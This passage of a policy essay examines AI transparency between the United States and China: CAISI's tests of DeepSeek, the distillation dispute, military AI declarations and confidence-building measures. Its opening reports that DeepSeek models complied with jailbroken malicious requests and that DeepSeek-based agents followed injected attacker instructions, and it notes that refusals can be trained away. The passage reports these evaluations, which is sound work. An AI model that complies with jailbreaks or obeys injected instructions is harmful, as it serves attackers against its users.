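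CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking method was used, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents based on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as agents based on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had inserted into their tasks. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

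These results are useful to a company choosing a model, and outsiders can repeat much of the work. They are less useful for judging China as a partner in an agreement, because they leave out any models that its armed forces or laboratories have not released. Even the difference in safeguards matters less than it looks, since users can remove the refusals with further training.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the results as proof that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A Chinese official could reasonably have read the evaluation as sales material, even if every figure was correct. That reading would resemble Dong's complaint that American institutions choose the standards by which others judge Chinese models. China also cannot easily run a similar evaluation of American models, because the weights of most leading ones are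 secret and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. DeepSeek's greater openness about its weights therefore made its models easier for critics to test.

The dispute over distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) was more hostile. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", TNW reported. The technique is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing models. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as standard practice in July talks. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar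 with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The American accusation is about the scale of the distillation and whether companies broke terms of service to do it, while the Chinese reply is about whether distillation is normal. Account records could help show whether the accusation is true. But publishing them might show the accused companies how the Americans detected the distillation, much as a full answer about the 9M729 missile could have helped Russia hide the next one.

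This dispute also makes it harder to open a model's raw written reasoning to inspectors, since competitors could use it for distillation. An American company that believes Chinese competitors are already copying its models will be reluctant to show a Chinese inspector more model output than customers see.

Unilateral scrutiny has probably given Washington some accurate information about Chinese models and given Beijing another grievance. The grievance did not stop the talks, since Trump and Xi agreed on the dialogue and the channel about two weeks after the distillation accusations. There is no sign that the scrutiny made either government more willing to show its own systems. The same tests might cause less offence if both countries ran them on the same published model, Chinese or American, and compared results. Each would learn whether the other's laboratories were competent and honest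 without having to reveal a secret.

### Armed forces that are transparent to themselves

In February 2023, the United States launched a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not, and it is not legally binding. It asks states to develop military AI using methods, data sources, design procedures and documents that are "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". This provision therefore covers transparency within each state's own military. States also agree to release "appropriate information" about how they follow the declaration, but each decides what is appropriate.

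An early version asked states to keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. The final text of November 2023 dropped this request. A year later, Biden and Xi made their own promise on the subject.

Transparency within a country's military can still protect a rival. In September 2026, CNN reported that American forces at sea had mistaken an ordinary merchant ship for one carrying nuclear material because an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The forces were preparing to intercept and board the ship when an officer looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered that AI had helped to produce it. CCTV News, which retold the story for Chinese viewers, said the discovery came just before the forces were due to act.

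If the ship had been Chinese, that officer's check would have helped China more than any right to inspect, because no foreign inspector could have examined the report in time. Requiring a label on every AI-assisted intelligence report might prevent similar errors, but China would not know whether American officers complied. It learned of this case from journalists. Chinese officials might conclude from the safe ending that American checks work, or they might conclude from the episode that American forces rely on unreliable chatbots.

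Support for common rules on military AI has weakened among the strongest powers. The main forum is a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's call to action in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed document. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration, but the United States and China did not, Reuters reported.

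The A Coruña declaration was mild. It affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged states to test them, assess their risks and share information about national oversight where security allowed. Several delegates told Reuters that strained relations between the United States and Europe had made some countries reluctant to sign. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, since governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves while their adversaries move ahead.

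American policy was already openly competitive. In early 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first" and spoke of winning a race. Publishing a strategy is a form of transparency, but it reduces a rival's fear only if the intentions it reveals are reassuring. CCTV News used this one as evidence that military AI was becoming more dangerous.

### Measures that a rival could observe

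Confidence-building measures might achieve more, because they don't require rivals to agree on limits. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed several in *AI and International Stability* (2021). One was an agreement on autonomous vehicles, based on the 1972 American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. It would set rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near another country's forces. States could also mark autonomous vehicles so that others recognise them, or keep them out of certain areas.

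These rules have an advantage over a promise about human control, because the other side can see whether a state is keeping them. If China agreed to keep its uncrewed boats 500 metres from American warships, American sailors could measure the distance, but they could not see whether a human had approved each movement. Such rules might also make a boat's behaviour more predictable, so that the other side is less likely to mistake it for one preparing to attack.

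A marking scheme would be less reliable because a country could leave the mark off a vehicle it wanted to disguise, or put it on a crewed ship to excuse aggressive behaviour as a software fault. Marking would help most with genuine accidents, which the American-Chinese channel is also meant to handle.

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), which records a workshop organised by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, looks more at civilian models. It recommends crisis hotlines, shared incident reports, joint exercises, published descriptions of models, methods for identifying AI-made content and the sharing of tests. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed to create would combine a hotline with shared incident reports. Joint exercises would be a sensible addition, because officials working through an imaginary accident together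 might discover that only one side considered it reportable.

### Whether distrust will defeat cooperation

There is good reason to expect little from all this, because neither government has become more willing to depend on the other. Bessent called the American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, and told the audience in New York that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences. Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in other countries' data centres. Bessent said China has ordered few of the chips it is still allowed to buy because it is trying to make its own.

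Trump's attitude to regulation limits what the talks can achieve. After the September summit, he was reluctant to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi's position is not necessarily more trustworthy, because the country that is behind has more to gain from a rule that slows both.

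Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution also warns that distrust could hinder progress, but thinks cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made a broader case for cooperation on Chinese television, saying that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent nuclear war because neither wanted one, and that no country wants AI to take over. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, was encouraged that the September summit emphasized officials, armed forces and crisis procedures, which might outlast a friendship between two presidents.

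Hinton is right that a shared fear can be enough. But Soviet and American leaders agreed about what a nuclear war would look like, while officials in Washington and Beijing may disagree about whether losing control of AI is likely, or more dangerous than losing the race. The argument is stronger for accidents. If one country's model breaks into a rival's power grid by mistake, neither country wants the error to lead to retaliation and conflict, so both gain from a true warning even if they remain hostile otherwise.

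Between countries that distrust each other, a promise about human control of weapons is thus nearly worthless as evidence, because no outsider can check it. Distrust is less of an obstacle to a warning that the recipient can compare with its own records, or to a rule about how close a drone may come to a ship. The most informative event would be a warning about an accident that the other country might never have discovered on its own, because a government that expected its rival to exploit every admission would have kept quiet.
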